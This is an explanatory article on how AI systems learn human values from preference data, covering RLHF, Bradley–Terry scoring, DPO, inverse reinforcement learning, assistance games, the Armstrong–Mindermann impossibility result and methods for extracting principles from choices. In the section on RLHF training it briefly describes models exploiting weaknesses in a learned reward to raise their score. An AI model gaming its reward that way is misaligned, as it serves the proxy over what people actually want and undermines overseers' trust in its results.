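# Learning human values from preference data: what an AI can extract and explain, and the risks of that knowledge

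## How does an AI learn human values from data?

Value learning is the attempt to give an AI system a model of what people care about by training it on records of what they choose, rate, do and write. Researchers took up the problem because nobody has managed to write human values down as rules a computer could follow. A programmer can specify what counts as winning at chess, but not what counts as a kind reply or a fair summary. People can still recognise a good result when they see one, so they judge the results, and a training procedure fits a rule to their judgements.

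The best-known application of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards for them and learns to favour those that brought higher rewards. In RLHF, the rewards come from a second model trained to predict what people prefer. Developers have used some version of RLHF to train most of the large language models behind today's chatbots.

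### Predicting, explaining and acting

The claim that a system "has learned human values" can mean that it predicts which of two options people will choose, that it can explain the choice by naming the values behind it, or that it acts on those values in its own tasks. A system can easily have one of these abilities without the others. A shopping site can predict that a customer will buy a tent without being able to explain why she wants one, and a chatbot can write a fluent essay on honesty and then invent a reference. In RLHF, one model predicts people's choices and another acts, but no part of the procedure is designed to explain the choices. Good prediction also doesn't guarantee good action. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert points out that developers train the predicting model to classify people's choices accurately, which is different from the quality of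 the chatbot they then build with it.

A preference is also different from a value. A preference is a particular person's ranking of one option above another in a particular situation. A value is something a person holds to be important across many situations and would give as a reason for a choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the textbook that goes with the lecture, gives two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one acknowledges the stress, suggests a single practice run and gives the user permission to rest. A reader who picks the warm reply expresses a preference, but the pick does not show which value was at work. The reader may care about kindness, think the practice run is sound advice, or simply like longer answers.

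A need is something whose lack makes a person's life worse, such as company, safety or rest. People need these things in different amounts, and a preference can conflict with a need. For example, someone who badly needs sleep may prefer the reply that keeps the conversation going. Definitions vary. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, provisionally defines a value as any factor that leads to preferences in people or helps to coordinate group decisions, which would include needs.

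A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked, and a revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what the person does. The two often differ. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) connects this problem to a long line of psychological research on the gap between attitudes and behaviour. It also adds the notion of an ideal preference, the one a person would have if rational and fully informed. Circumstances can also force a choice, so a revealed preference may reflect little more than a shortage of money or time.

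The preference data used to train chatbots is hard to class as either stated or revealed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) classes a direct comparison between two options as a stated preference. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of such comparisons to the economists' theory of revealed preference. A rater who picks one option is answering a question, but developers treat the answer as behaviour from which to infer something deeper. Unlike a shopper, though, the rater does not have to live with the choice.

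### From comparisons to a score

The modern method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs on Atari games and simulated robots. They showed a contractor two clips of a program's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. The contractor could also call the clips equally good or decline to compare them, and took three to five seconds to answer on average. The researchers trained the program on most of the tasks they tried with feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with its environment. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour that is hard to specify with a hand-written reward.

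To turn such comparisons into numbers, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assigns each option a score r and predicts the share of people who will choose A over B from the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose that 100 people compare the warm reply, A, with the blunt reply, B, and 73 of them choose A. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so the warm reply scores about 1 point higher than the blunt one. If the gap were 2 points, the model would predict that about 88 people in 100 choose A.

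| Score gap, r(A) − r(B) | Predicted choices of A, out of 100 | Penalty if a person chooses A | Penalty if a person chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Elo ratings in chess use the same idea. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A reward model's scores are also meaningful only relative to each other. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 4 does not by itself show that a reply is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

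The formula also assumes that people's preferences add up. If A beats B by 1 point and B beats C by 1 point, then A must beat C by 2, and 88 people in 100 should choose A over C. Real choices may not follow this pattern. Lambert notes that people's preferences drift while they are labelling, depend on how the interface frames the question, and can be circular when the options are complex, so that people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

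A reward model extends these scores to replies that nobody has rated. Developers usually build one from an existing language model: they attach a small final layer that reads the model's internal representation of a prompt and reply, and puts out a single number. They then show it pairs in which a person chose one reply (y_c) and rejected the other (y_r), and adjust it to make this penalty as small as possible on average:

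loss = −log σ(r(y_c) − r(y_r))

The last two columns of the table give the penalty for each gap. A model receives a large penalty when it scores the wrong reply much higher, and a moderate penalty every time it scores the two replies about equally. For the two replies above, which people chose 73 and 27 times, the average penalty is 0.69 at a gap of 0, about 0.58 at a gap of 1, and about 0.67 at a gap of 2. Fitting therefore settles near a gap of 1, which reproduces the split of 73 to 27. This procedure is logistic regression on score differences.

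People sometimes slip even when one option is plainly better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Under that assumption, a gap of 2 predicts about 84 choices in 100 instead of 88, and no gap predicts more than 95.

### From a score to a chatbot

A reward model only scores replies, so developers still have to train a language model to produce good ones. The classic recipe, which OpenAI published in 2022 for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, has three steps, and Lambert gives their approximate sizes. The recipe starts with a base model, which can only continue a text. In Lambert's example, a base model given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" adds the name, followed by unrelated dates and treaties. First, OpenAI trained such a model on about 10,000 examples, mostly human-written, of questions with good answers. Second,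 it collected comparisons of replies to about 33,000 prompts and fitted a reward model to them. Third, it had the language model write replies to about 31,000 prompts, scored them with the reward model, and adjusted the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

The last step needs a brake. The reward model is only an estimate, and a language model under pressure to raise its score will sooner or later produce replies that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. In symbols, they maximise

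E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y a reply, π the model in training and π_ref the model it started as. The term KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models differ in the probabilities they give to replies. A large β keeps the new model close to the old one, while a small β leaves it freer to chase the score. Christiano and colleagues found another safeguard: they went on collecting human comparisons during training, which kept their programs from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

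In May 2023 Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers could leave out the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rests on a piece of algebra. The objective above has a known best solution, in which the trained model gives each reply a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Read backwards, that equation expresses the score in terms of the two models:

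r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. Developers can put the remaining terms into the penalty used for the reward model and use it to adjust the language model itself. In effect, DPO raises the probability of chosen replies and lowers that of rejected ones, each measured against the starting model. For example, if β is 0.5, a score gap of 1 means that training has multiplied the odds of the chosen reply against the rejected one by about 7.4.

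DPO greatly reduced the compute needed for preference training, although Lambert recounts that it produced no notable models for some months, until several teams found that it needed a lower learning rate. To learn values, it uses the same comparisons as RLHF and assumes the same formula, but the score is now implicit in the language model, so developers have no separate scoring model to examine.

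### Learning from behaviour, from cooperation and from text

Inverse reinforcement learning infers values from what people do, without asking them to compare options. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the method in 2000. It looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and learns how to behave. Given a record of a taxi driver's routes, an algorithm might try out candidate rewards, such as saving time, saving tolls or avoiding motorways, and favour those that make the recorded routes likely. To allow for mistakes, the usual assumption, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it, is that a person takes choice c with a probability proportional to exp(β · E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice and β here measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random,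 and as β grows the choices approach perfection. With two options and β = 1, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. The method needs demonstrations, so it can't be used for tasks that people can judge but not perform. The same behaviour also fits many combinations of goals and errors, so the algorithm needs assumptions beyond the behavioural data to choose among them.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called the assistance game, lets the person help the robot learn. In the version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person and a robot act in the same environment and both aim to maximise the person's reward function, which only the person knows. The robot therefore has a reason to watch the person, ask questions and accept correction. Suppose the robot assigns a 60% probability to its owner wanting coffee and 40% to tea, and that the right drink is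 worth 1 and the wrong one −1. Making coffee at once has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If interrupting the owner subtracts 0.1, asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The idea of an agent that weighs many possible utility functions by their probability is older; GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Value Learning* credits it to a 2011 proposal by Daniel Dewey. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case of the assistance game in which the person can only state preferences.

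Written text supplies a third kind of evidence. Before raters see a language model, developers pretrain it to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, much of which consists of people advising, praising, blaming and arguing with one another. A model that predicts such passages well must have learned a good deal about how people use words like "honest" or "cruel". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models may in this way approximate the meaning of many evaluative concepts, which would explain why they often use the words aptly. Some researchers choose the texts deliberately. One team in the literature that Smart and colleagues reviewed trained a model on Chinese laws and writings on morality. Text has an advantage over comparisons because it contains reasons. But it also records every value that people have written about, including vicious ones, and learning to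 predict what people write about kindness does not by itself make a model kind. Developers have to use later training to select which patterns the finished system will follow.

### Are preferences a good stand-in for values?

All the methods that learn from choices assume that a person's choices, suitably processed, amount to that person's values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this view preferentist and reject it, partly because "preference" is what philosophers call a thin concept. A preference only ranks one option as better than another, whereas thick concepts such as honesty, beauty and health also describe the thing being evaluated.

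The difference matters when the options change. Suppose three readers all chose the warm reply to the panicking speaker, one for its kindness, one for its advice and one for its length, so their records are identical. If they then choose between a short, kind reply and a long, cold one, the first and third readers will choose differently. The original choice gives a reward model no information about which reply each reader will prefer. Developers can learn more about these preferences by adding comparisons that vary one feature at a time, but they need some idea of the readers' reasons to decide which features to vary.

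Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that a single number can represent what people want. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at risk of severe poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. These goods are so different that the person may not rank either above the other, yet not consider them equal. Scores cannot express this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The problem also appears in experiments, and Li cites two from 2019 in which about half of the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference do not allow. In the 2017 experiments on games and robots, contractors could mark two clips as impossible to compare, but the researchers left those pairs out of the data, so the reward model was not trained on the cases where the theory behind it fails.

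Sotala (2016) makes an older version of this criticism in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*. He argues that economists treat preferences as black boxes that turn a situation into a decision, which hides the conflicts within a person. In one psychological test, a child points at either a tray of five treats or a tray of two, and receives the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five even though they understand the rule. An observer who went by their choices alone would conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

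Sotala's other example is a change in American property law, which once gave a landowner everything above the land without limit. Under that rule, aeroplanes would have trespassed on every property they flew over. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress and the Supreme Court limited the right, and they could do so sensibly because they could consider its purpose. A record showing only that people preferred unlimited ownership would have given them no guidance. Sotala proposes that values are concepts that summarise the kinds of situation in which a person has found reward before, and which the person has come to care about for their own sake.

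Smart and colleagues, from Google and several other institutions, read 94 papers on value alignment to measure how far the field relies on preferences. They found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% relied on maximising a utility function in some form. Only 9% started from principles. The group drew its sample from papers that cite four well-known works on training with human feedback, so a heavy reliance on preferences was to be expected, and the sample stops in 2024. The annotators also found some of their questions hard to apply. They agreed on 86% of papers when deciding between preferences and principles, but on only 53% when deciding whether a paper's notion of values was thick or thin. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values at all, which is not much better than chance given how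 lopsided the answers were. The review is good evidence that the most-cited work in this tradition seldom discusses what values are, but weaker evidence for any exact percentage.

The defence of comparisons is mainly practical. Lambert agrees with much of the criticism and calls preferences an imperfect way to formulate the problem, but observes that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. A comparison takes seconds, requires no theory of value, and gives a training procedure data it can use directly. Ordinary users supply comparisons for free when a chatbot shows them two replies side by side. Nobody has shown how to collect thick descriptions of people's reasons as quickly and cheaply.

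The defence is strong for prediction, because a developer can use scores to forecast which reply people will like without believing that scores are values. InstructGPT's developers wrote that they had matched the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to human values in any broader sense. The defence is much weaker for explanation, because the data never included the raters' reasons. For action, its strength depends on how far the system strays from the situations that raters saw. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another, but object to it as the foundation for a general assistant. They offer arguments and a research agenda but no experiment, so where scores stop working as a stand-in for values remains an empirical question.

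If low cost is a reason to collect comparisons, it is also a reason to get them from another AI instead of people, since AI comparisons cost even less. Those who defend comparisons on grounds of cost may not welcome this conclusion. Smart and colleagues found papers that dispensed with human raters for this reason, a trend they call "alignment without humans".

### Which methods developers use in 2026

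Preference training is still a standard step in training, but no longer the central one. In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert divides training after pretraining into instruction tuning on example answers, preference tuning by RLHF, DPO and related methods, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The third method uses no model of human taste and bases the reward on a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests. Most of the recent innovation and a growing share of the computing power have gone into this method. Preference tuning is used for qualities that no test can check, especially tone, style and helpfulness.

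The mix of training methods has shifted quickly. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, used about a million instruction examples, about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek trained its 2025 reasoning model, R1, at large scale on verifiable problems first and added reward models for general preferences in the final stage. Several developers have since begun to train specialist models, for instance in mathematics or coding, and then train one general model to imitate the specialists on replies that the general model writes itself. Moonshot's Kimi K3 draws on nine such specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each draw on more than ten. Zhipu's GLM-5 goes through three stages of reinforcement learning before the imitation step.

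DPO was most popular among open models in 2023 and 2024. Developers still use it, but Lambert judges that full reinforcement learning, though harder to run, generally gives better results. Many comparisons now come from other language models, which compare replies using a written rubric or a constitution, a list of principles in plain language. Inverse reinforcement learning is clearly related to reward modelling, but Lambert calls it "oddly absent from RLHF practice". The assistance game has also been used more to think about the problem than to train models.

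Much of this account comes from developers who publish their methods. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude run many rounds of training and have not released the full details. They buy human comparisons from specialist vendors, where a few batches can cost about half a million dollars, and give the raters long written instructions that outsiders rarely see. OpenAI has published the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. Lambert points out in his lecture that outsiders cannot check whether the raters' choices followed their instructions, or whether the finished model follows the choices or the instructions.

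## Can a person's values be deduced from behaviour alone?

A person's values cannot be deduced from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this for an ideal observer who knows the whole human policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. Such an observer can predict the person perfectly but still cannot work out what the person wants.

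In their argument, behaviour results from two hidden things. The reward function, R, gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. The planner, p, turns those wants into actions, and contains all of the person's skill, bias and weakness. In symbols, p(R) = π, where π now stands for the human policy. The observer sees only π and has to recover both p and R, like a pupil who is given the product of two numbers and must name them both.

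Take a man on a diet who eats cake whenever someone offers it. At least four accounts of him fit:

| Account | What he wants | How he chooses | What would help him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake-lover | Cake, more than weight loss | Picks what he wants most | More cake |
| Weak will | Weight loss, more than cake | Gives in to whatever is in front of him | Keeping cake out of sight |
| Contrarian | Above all, to avoid cake | Reliably picks what he wants least | Taking the choice out of his hands |
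| Creature of habit | Nothing | Repeats fixed responses | Nothing |

More evidence about his behaviour would not settle what he wants. Suppose that he also leaves cake off his shopping list and tells friends that he regrets every slice. Most people would conclude that he is weak-willed, but he might love cake, enjoy it only in company, and voice regret because his friends expect it. What he says is also behaviour, so it is already part of the human policy, and an observer can adjust each account to fit it. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any set of wants. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this in one line: for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy regardless.

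Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities, such as the arbitrary zero point of the scores. Watching a person in enough different environments removes most of the remaining doubt if the person chooses perfectly, but further watching does not help if the person may be irrational in unknown ways. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay by one of the paper's authors, compares the problem to a pair of scientific theories that make identical predictions. No data could separate the theories, and anyone who only wants predictions can use either. But a helper has to act on one account of the dieter or another, and the accounts call for different actions. Armstrong and Mindermann also borrow a related result from work on corrupted rewards, which shows that whatever a completely ignorant helper does, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible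 loss.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether this rule, Occam's razor, would pick out the right planner and reward. They measured the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

Suppose that the shortest program for the dieter's whole policy is a million bits long. No planner and reward that fit his behaviour can be much shorter, because running the planner on the reward reproduces the policy. The account that treats him as a creature of habit comes very close to this minimum. It sets his reward to zero everywhere, and its planner is the million-bit policy with a short instruction to follow it. Another account is just as short. It gives him a reward of 1 for whatever he does at each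 moment and 0 for anything else, and its planner always takes the highest reward available, which implies that he never makes a mistake. A search for the simplest explanation could easily stop at one of these accounts, and neither is useful to someone trying to help him.

A realistic account seems to need more bits, because it must specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people's wants would have to separate the effect of the digits from the desire for chocolate for each person. They argue only informally that a realistic account needs more bits, and they call this claim a conjecture.

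A second result is more damaging and does not depend on the conjecture. Any account of a person predicts the same behaviour if every want and the planner are both reversed. If cake is worth 2 to the dieter, fruit is worth 1, and he picks the higher number, he eats cake. If cake is worth −2, fruit is worth −1, and he picks the lower number, he also eats cake. The reversal takes only a line or two of code, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's wants from their opposites. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem. Someone could design a programming language in which the right answer is the shortest program, but they would need to know the answer first.

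### The assumptions that fill the gap

People often agree about which of each other's actions are mistakes. Since the theorem applies to people as well as machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, meaning premises about which behaviour expresses a value and which is a mistake. They link the need for these assumptions to David Hume's argument that what ought to be cannot be deduced from what is.

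Preference learning already relies on an assumption about how people make mistakes. The Bradley–Terry formula and its relatives treat errors as random, and as rarer when the difference between the options is larger. This suits slips of attention, but not weak will, which biases choices in the same direction every time. If a dieter takes cake over fruit nine times out of ten out of weak will, the formula scores cake about 2.2 points higher, as if the dieter had a strong desire for it.

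Other normative assumptions are closer to common sense. Choices people make sober and rested are a better guide to their values than those they make drunk or exhausted. A choice that someone regrets the next morning was probably a mistake. The digits of a person's social security number should not affect how much they are willing to pay for chocolate. People mostly mean what they say about their aims. These assumptions all have exceptions. A shy person may speak frankly only after a drink, and someone may regret a slice of cake only because a friend was unkind about it.

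An observer might do better by examining how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls instead of folding. She may want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will win. She calls in both cases, though she is trying to win in the first and lose in the second. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could check whether it estimates its chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad. But the engineer would need to know what each part of the program represents. Nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain like this, so an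 observer would need further assumptions to interpret them.

### How accurate do the assumptions have to be?

If assumptions are unavoidable, rough ones might still be good enough. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, at Oxford, have studied this mathematically for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. They call a reward partially identifiable when behaviour narrows it down to a set of candidates but not to a single one.

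Most of these algorithms assume that people discount the future exponentially, so that a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as one now, where γ is a number no greater than 1. Psychological experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt), describes people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example with k = 1. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits a step after that have a reward of 30. To someone deciding whether to join, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so he buys the membership. Once he has it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 and going home 0, so he goes home.

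Exponential discounters are the only people who never reverse themselves like this. For everyone else, the best plan depends on which moment's judgement counts. The man who joins the gym and later skips the exercise has the same reward function both times, so an AI meant to help him has to choose which of his judgements to follow. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any non-exponential discounting, inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot recover enough of the reward to identify the right course of action.

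*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) covers the standard models of behaviour, in which people choose perfectly or with random noise. Under these models, behaviour leaves some ambiguity about the reward. This ambiguity does no harm while the AI uses the inferred reward in the environment where it learned it, but good results are not guaranteed in a new environment. The standard noise models tolerate several kinds of error about how people choose, but even a tiny error about how people discount the future can badly distort the inferred reward.

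Suppose, for example, that an algorithm assumes a discount factor γ of 0.9. It can add to any candidate reward a bonus of 9 for entering a café and a penalty of 10 for leaving one step later. Its predictions stay the same, because on entry the later penalty counts for 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the person's true γ is 0.95, the penalty counts for 9.5, and each visit appears to reduce their total reward by 0.5. With a bonus of 900 and a penalty of 1,000, the reduction is 50. The observed behaviour fits both pairs of figures equally well. Skalse and Abate show that no error in γ is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the learned and true rewards, on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible distance. At 0.5, the learned reward is almost unrelated to the true one.

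These theorems concern the worst case, which may be rare. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Better models therefore help, although the theorems show that a nearly correct model is not enough by itself to justify trusting the learned reward.

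### The inversion problem

Products that learn from clicks and purchases already run into these difficulties. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary smart pantry that restocks itself based on what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos, so he has always bought a few small bags to limit himself. The pantry detects that he finishes every bag and starts ordering large ones. It predicts his eating very accurately, but he ends up eating far more than he wants to. Kleinberg and colleagues call a task an inversion problem when its goal depends on a mental state, such as a preference or a considered judgement, that the behavioural data do not measure. More data improve the prediction of behaviour, but inferring the mental state also requires a theory of how mental states produce behaviour.

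An audit of Facebook suggests that behaviour can be a poor guide to what people value. Facebook's Feed algorithm ranks friends' posts by how likely a user is to engage with them. In the United States, it placed posts by Black friends systematically lower for white users, and did the reverse for Black users. In India, it placed posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. Yet when the auditors asked which posts users would like to see, users valued the two groups' posts about equally. The auditors did not find the pattern in Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Feed had apparently learned from what people do when they scroll without thinking.

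Experts' decisions have the same weakness when used as training data. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, and an algorithm trained to predict their diagnoses learns from the ones they made when tired along with the rest. As far as Kleinberg and colleagues know, developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

The proposed remedies are partial but practical. A platform can compare quick actions such as clicks with slower ones such as reading to the end, and treat a large gap between them as a warning. It can also survey a small sample of users about what they want, learn how their answers relate to their behaviour, and use that to estimate what other users want. Search engines made a similar correction years ago, when eye-tracking studies showed that people click on the top results partly because they are at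 the top.

These remedies work by adding a normative assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues define a preference as what a person would choose with more deliberation, so when clicks and survey answers conflict, they favour the survey. That seems right for Doritos but is less obviously right in general. They note that in familiar, well-practised situations, automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones. A person who says in a survey that she wants more documentaries may also be describing someone she would like to be.

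### Do people have definite values at all?

Behaviour can hide a person's values, but a more radical objection is that there may be no definite values to find. On this view, "values" are a convenient way to describe people, much as a mapmaker might count a ridge with several peaks as one mountain or three, depending on how closely they look. Someone who has never thought about whether she prefers tea or coffee may form a preference only when a waiter asks, and that preference may depend on how he phrases the question.

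In a 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students to give a talk and placed a man in apparent distress on their route. Of the students who had time to spare, 63% stopped to help, but only 10% of those in a hurry did. How much a student valued helping others seems to have mattered less than whether he was late. An AI that learned only from the hurried students would form a very different picture of what theology students care about than one that learned only from those with time to spare.

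Armstrong replies that people largely agree about what counts as a mistake. Almost everyone regards the effect of the social security digits as a bias, not a taste, and almost everyone thinks that people reason worse when drunk. If so, an AI can build an account of what a person wants by using standards that the person and most others accept, without having to find a list of values written somewhere in the brain. Whether this counts as discovering values or constructing them makes little practical difference. The reply is convincing for clear cases. Hardly anyone wants to be injured, and no plausible set of assumptions would lead an AI to conclude otherwise.

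People agree less than the reply suggests, and Armstrong and Mindermann supply some of the evidence. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a puzzle in which common choices between gambles violate a standard axiom of rationality. The participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. A 1984 comparison found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Some people would say that the hurried students failed to live up to their values, and others would say that the students valued being on time. Where people disagree like this, an AI has to adopt somebody's standard, and the objection that there is no single fact to find is strongest.

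### Can language models supply what behaviour lacks?

The most promising answer to the theorem is that language models may already have learned the missing assumptions from their training text, in which people make excuses and tell others that they did not really want what they chose. Given the dieter's story, with the shopping list and the regrets, a model would probably judge it as most readers would.

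This would not contradict the theorem, because the model would take its normative assumptions from people instead of deducing them from behaviour. But writing is also a kind of behaviour, so the approach still assumes that what people write about their reasons is broadly sincere and correct. That is a much weaker assumption than a hand-written list of every human bias and its strength. The model would also inherit the standards of whoever wrote the texts, which matters if Americans and Indians explain the same act differently.

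*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) gives some grounds for doubt. It argues that language models treat human behaviour as evidence of preference even when it is not, and that their own biases arise partly from this error. In the first of its four studies, the researchers gave models examples of people preferring some currencies to others in ways that did not match the currencies' value. The paper also suggests that scientific articles describing a bias may make models more likely to show it, even when the articles clearly label it as a bias. If that is right, a model can read that a dieter was mistaken to choose cake and still learn mainly that people choose cake.

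Other work examines the choices that models themselves make. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) asks leading models classic psychology questions and classifies each answer as rational, as the error most people make, or as neither. According to a review of such research, *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), models' decisions fall between human bias and economic rationality. In some studies, models discounted the future more steeply than people do but chose more consistently between gambles. A model that assumed people discount the future as it does could wrongly infer what they want, in the way Skalse and Abate describe.

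This evidence bears only indirectly on whether models can recognise people's mistakes. A person can explain the sunk-cost fallacy and still sit through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. Similarly, a model that makes a human error may still be able to identify it in somebody else. A more direct test would be to give a model a record of one person's choices, ask it to mark the mistakes, and compare its answers with the person's own. Even that comparison would lack a fixed standard, because people's reports of their own values change with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

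## Can an AI put into words what people value?

An AI can write short descriptions of what people prefer, and the best of them predict a good share of people's choices. It is much less certain that they capture people's reasons. Researchers want such descriptions because users can dispute them, which they can't do with a bare score, such as 3.2 for a reply. For example, a user who reads "this person prefers short answers" can object that she wanted a short answer only that one time.

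### From choices to principles

In constitutional AI, a training method from 2022, a language model judges replies by a list of principles called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) reversed this process. It started with people's choices and searched for a short list of principles from which a language model could reproduce those choices.

The procedure first shows a language model one comparison at a time, along with the rater's choice, and prompts it for principles that might explain that choice. For the warm reply to the panicking speaker, the model might suggest "select the kinder response", "select the longer response" and "select the response with practical advice". Many suggestions are near-duplicates, so the procedure groups those with similar meanings and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle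 to every comparison and records whether the principle favours the first reply, favours the second or doesn't apply.

The final step filters the principles by their results. In a set of 1,000 comparisons, a principle that applies to 400 and matches the rater's choice in 260 of those earns 260 − 140 = 120 points. A principle that applies to only 50 is dropped even if it is right in 48, because the default setting removes any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of comparisons. The few principles with the highest scores become the constitution. When Findeis and colleagues left out the testing and filtering, results got worse on every dataset they tried, apparently because language models propose many explanations that sound plausible but are wrong.

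A constitution may also appear to work only because the model that applies it already shares the raters' preferences. This happened with AlpacaEval, a set of replies to instructions that human raters had compared. GPT-4o predicted the raters' choices about as well without a constitution as with one. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every choice in the data. On its own, GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed labels. With a constitution extracted from 65 of the reversed comparisons, it agreed with 66% of the labels on 65 others. In a larger run, with 324 comparisons in each half, the constitution raised agreement from 34% to 61%. GPT-4o's own preferences were opposed to the reversed labels, so the gain must have come from the constitution. However, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions.

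The method can also expose habits that raters would be unlikely to defend. One extracted principle was to select the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It matched 57% of choices on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. That is only slightly better than chance, but the principle applied to 97% of the comparisons, so a model trained on them would have many chances to learn it.

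### Finding features that nobody specified

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) start with the differences between replies and use people's choices only at the end. They convert each reply into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one reply's list from the other's in each pair. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small neural network learns 32 recurring features and describes each difference as a mixture of a few of them, typically about four.

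The features start out as numbers without names. GPT-5 looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in a phrase, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applies the phrase to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results track the feature's actual values. Finally, they estimate how each feature affects people's choices with a logistic regression:

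P(A chosen) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here z measures how much more of the feature reply A has than reply B, ℓ is the difference in their word counts, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. α, β and γ are fitted to the data, and β gives the feature's effect. Including ℓ separates that effect from people's preference for long replies.

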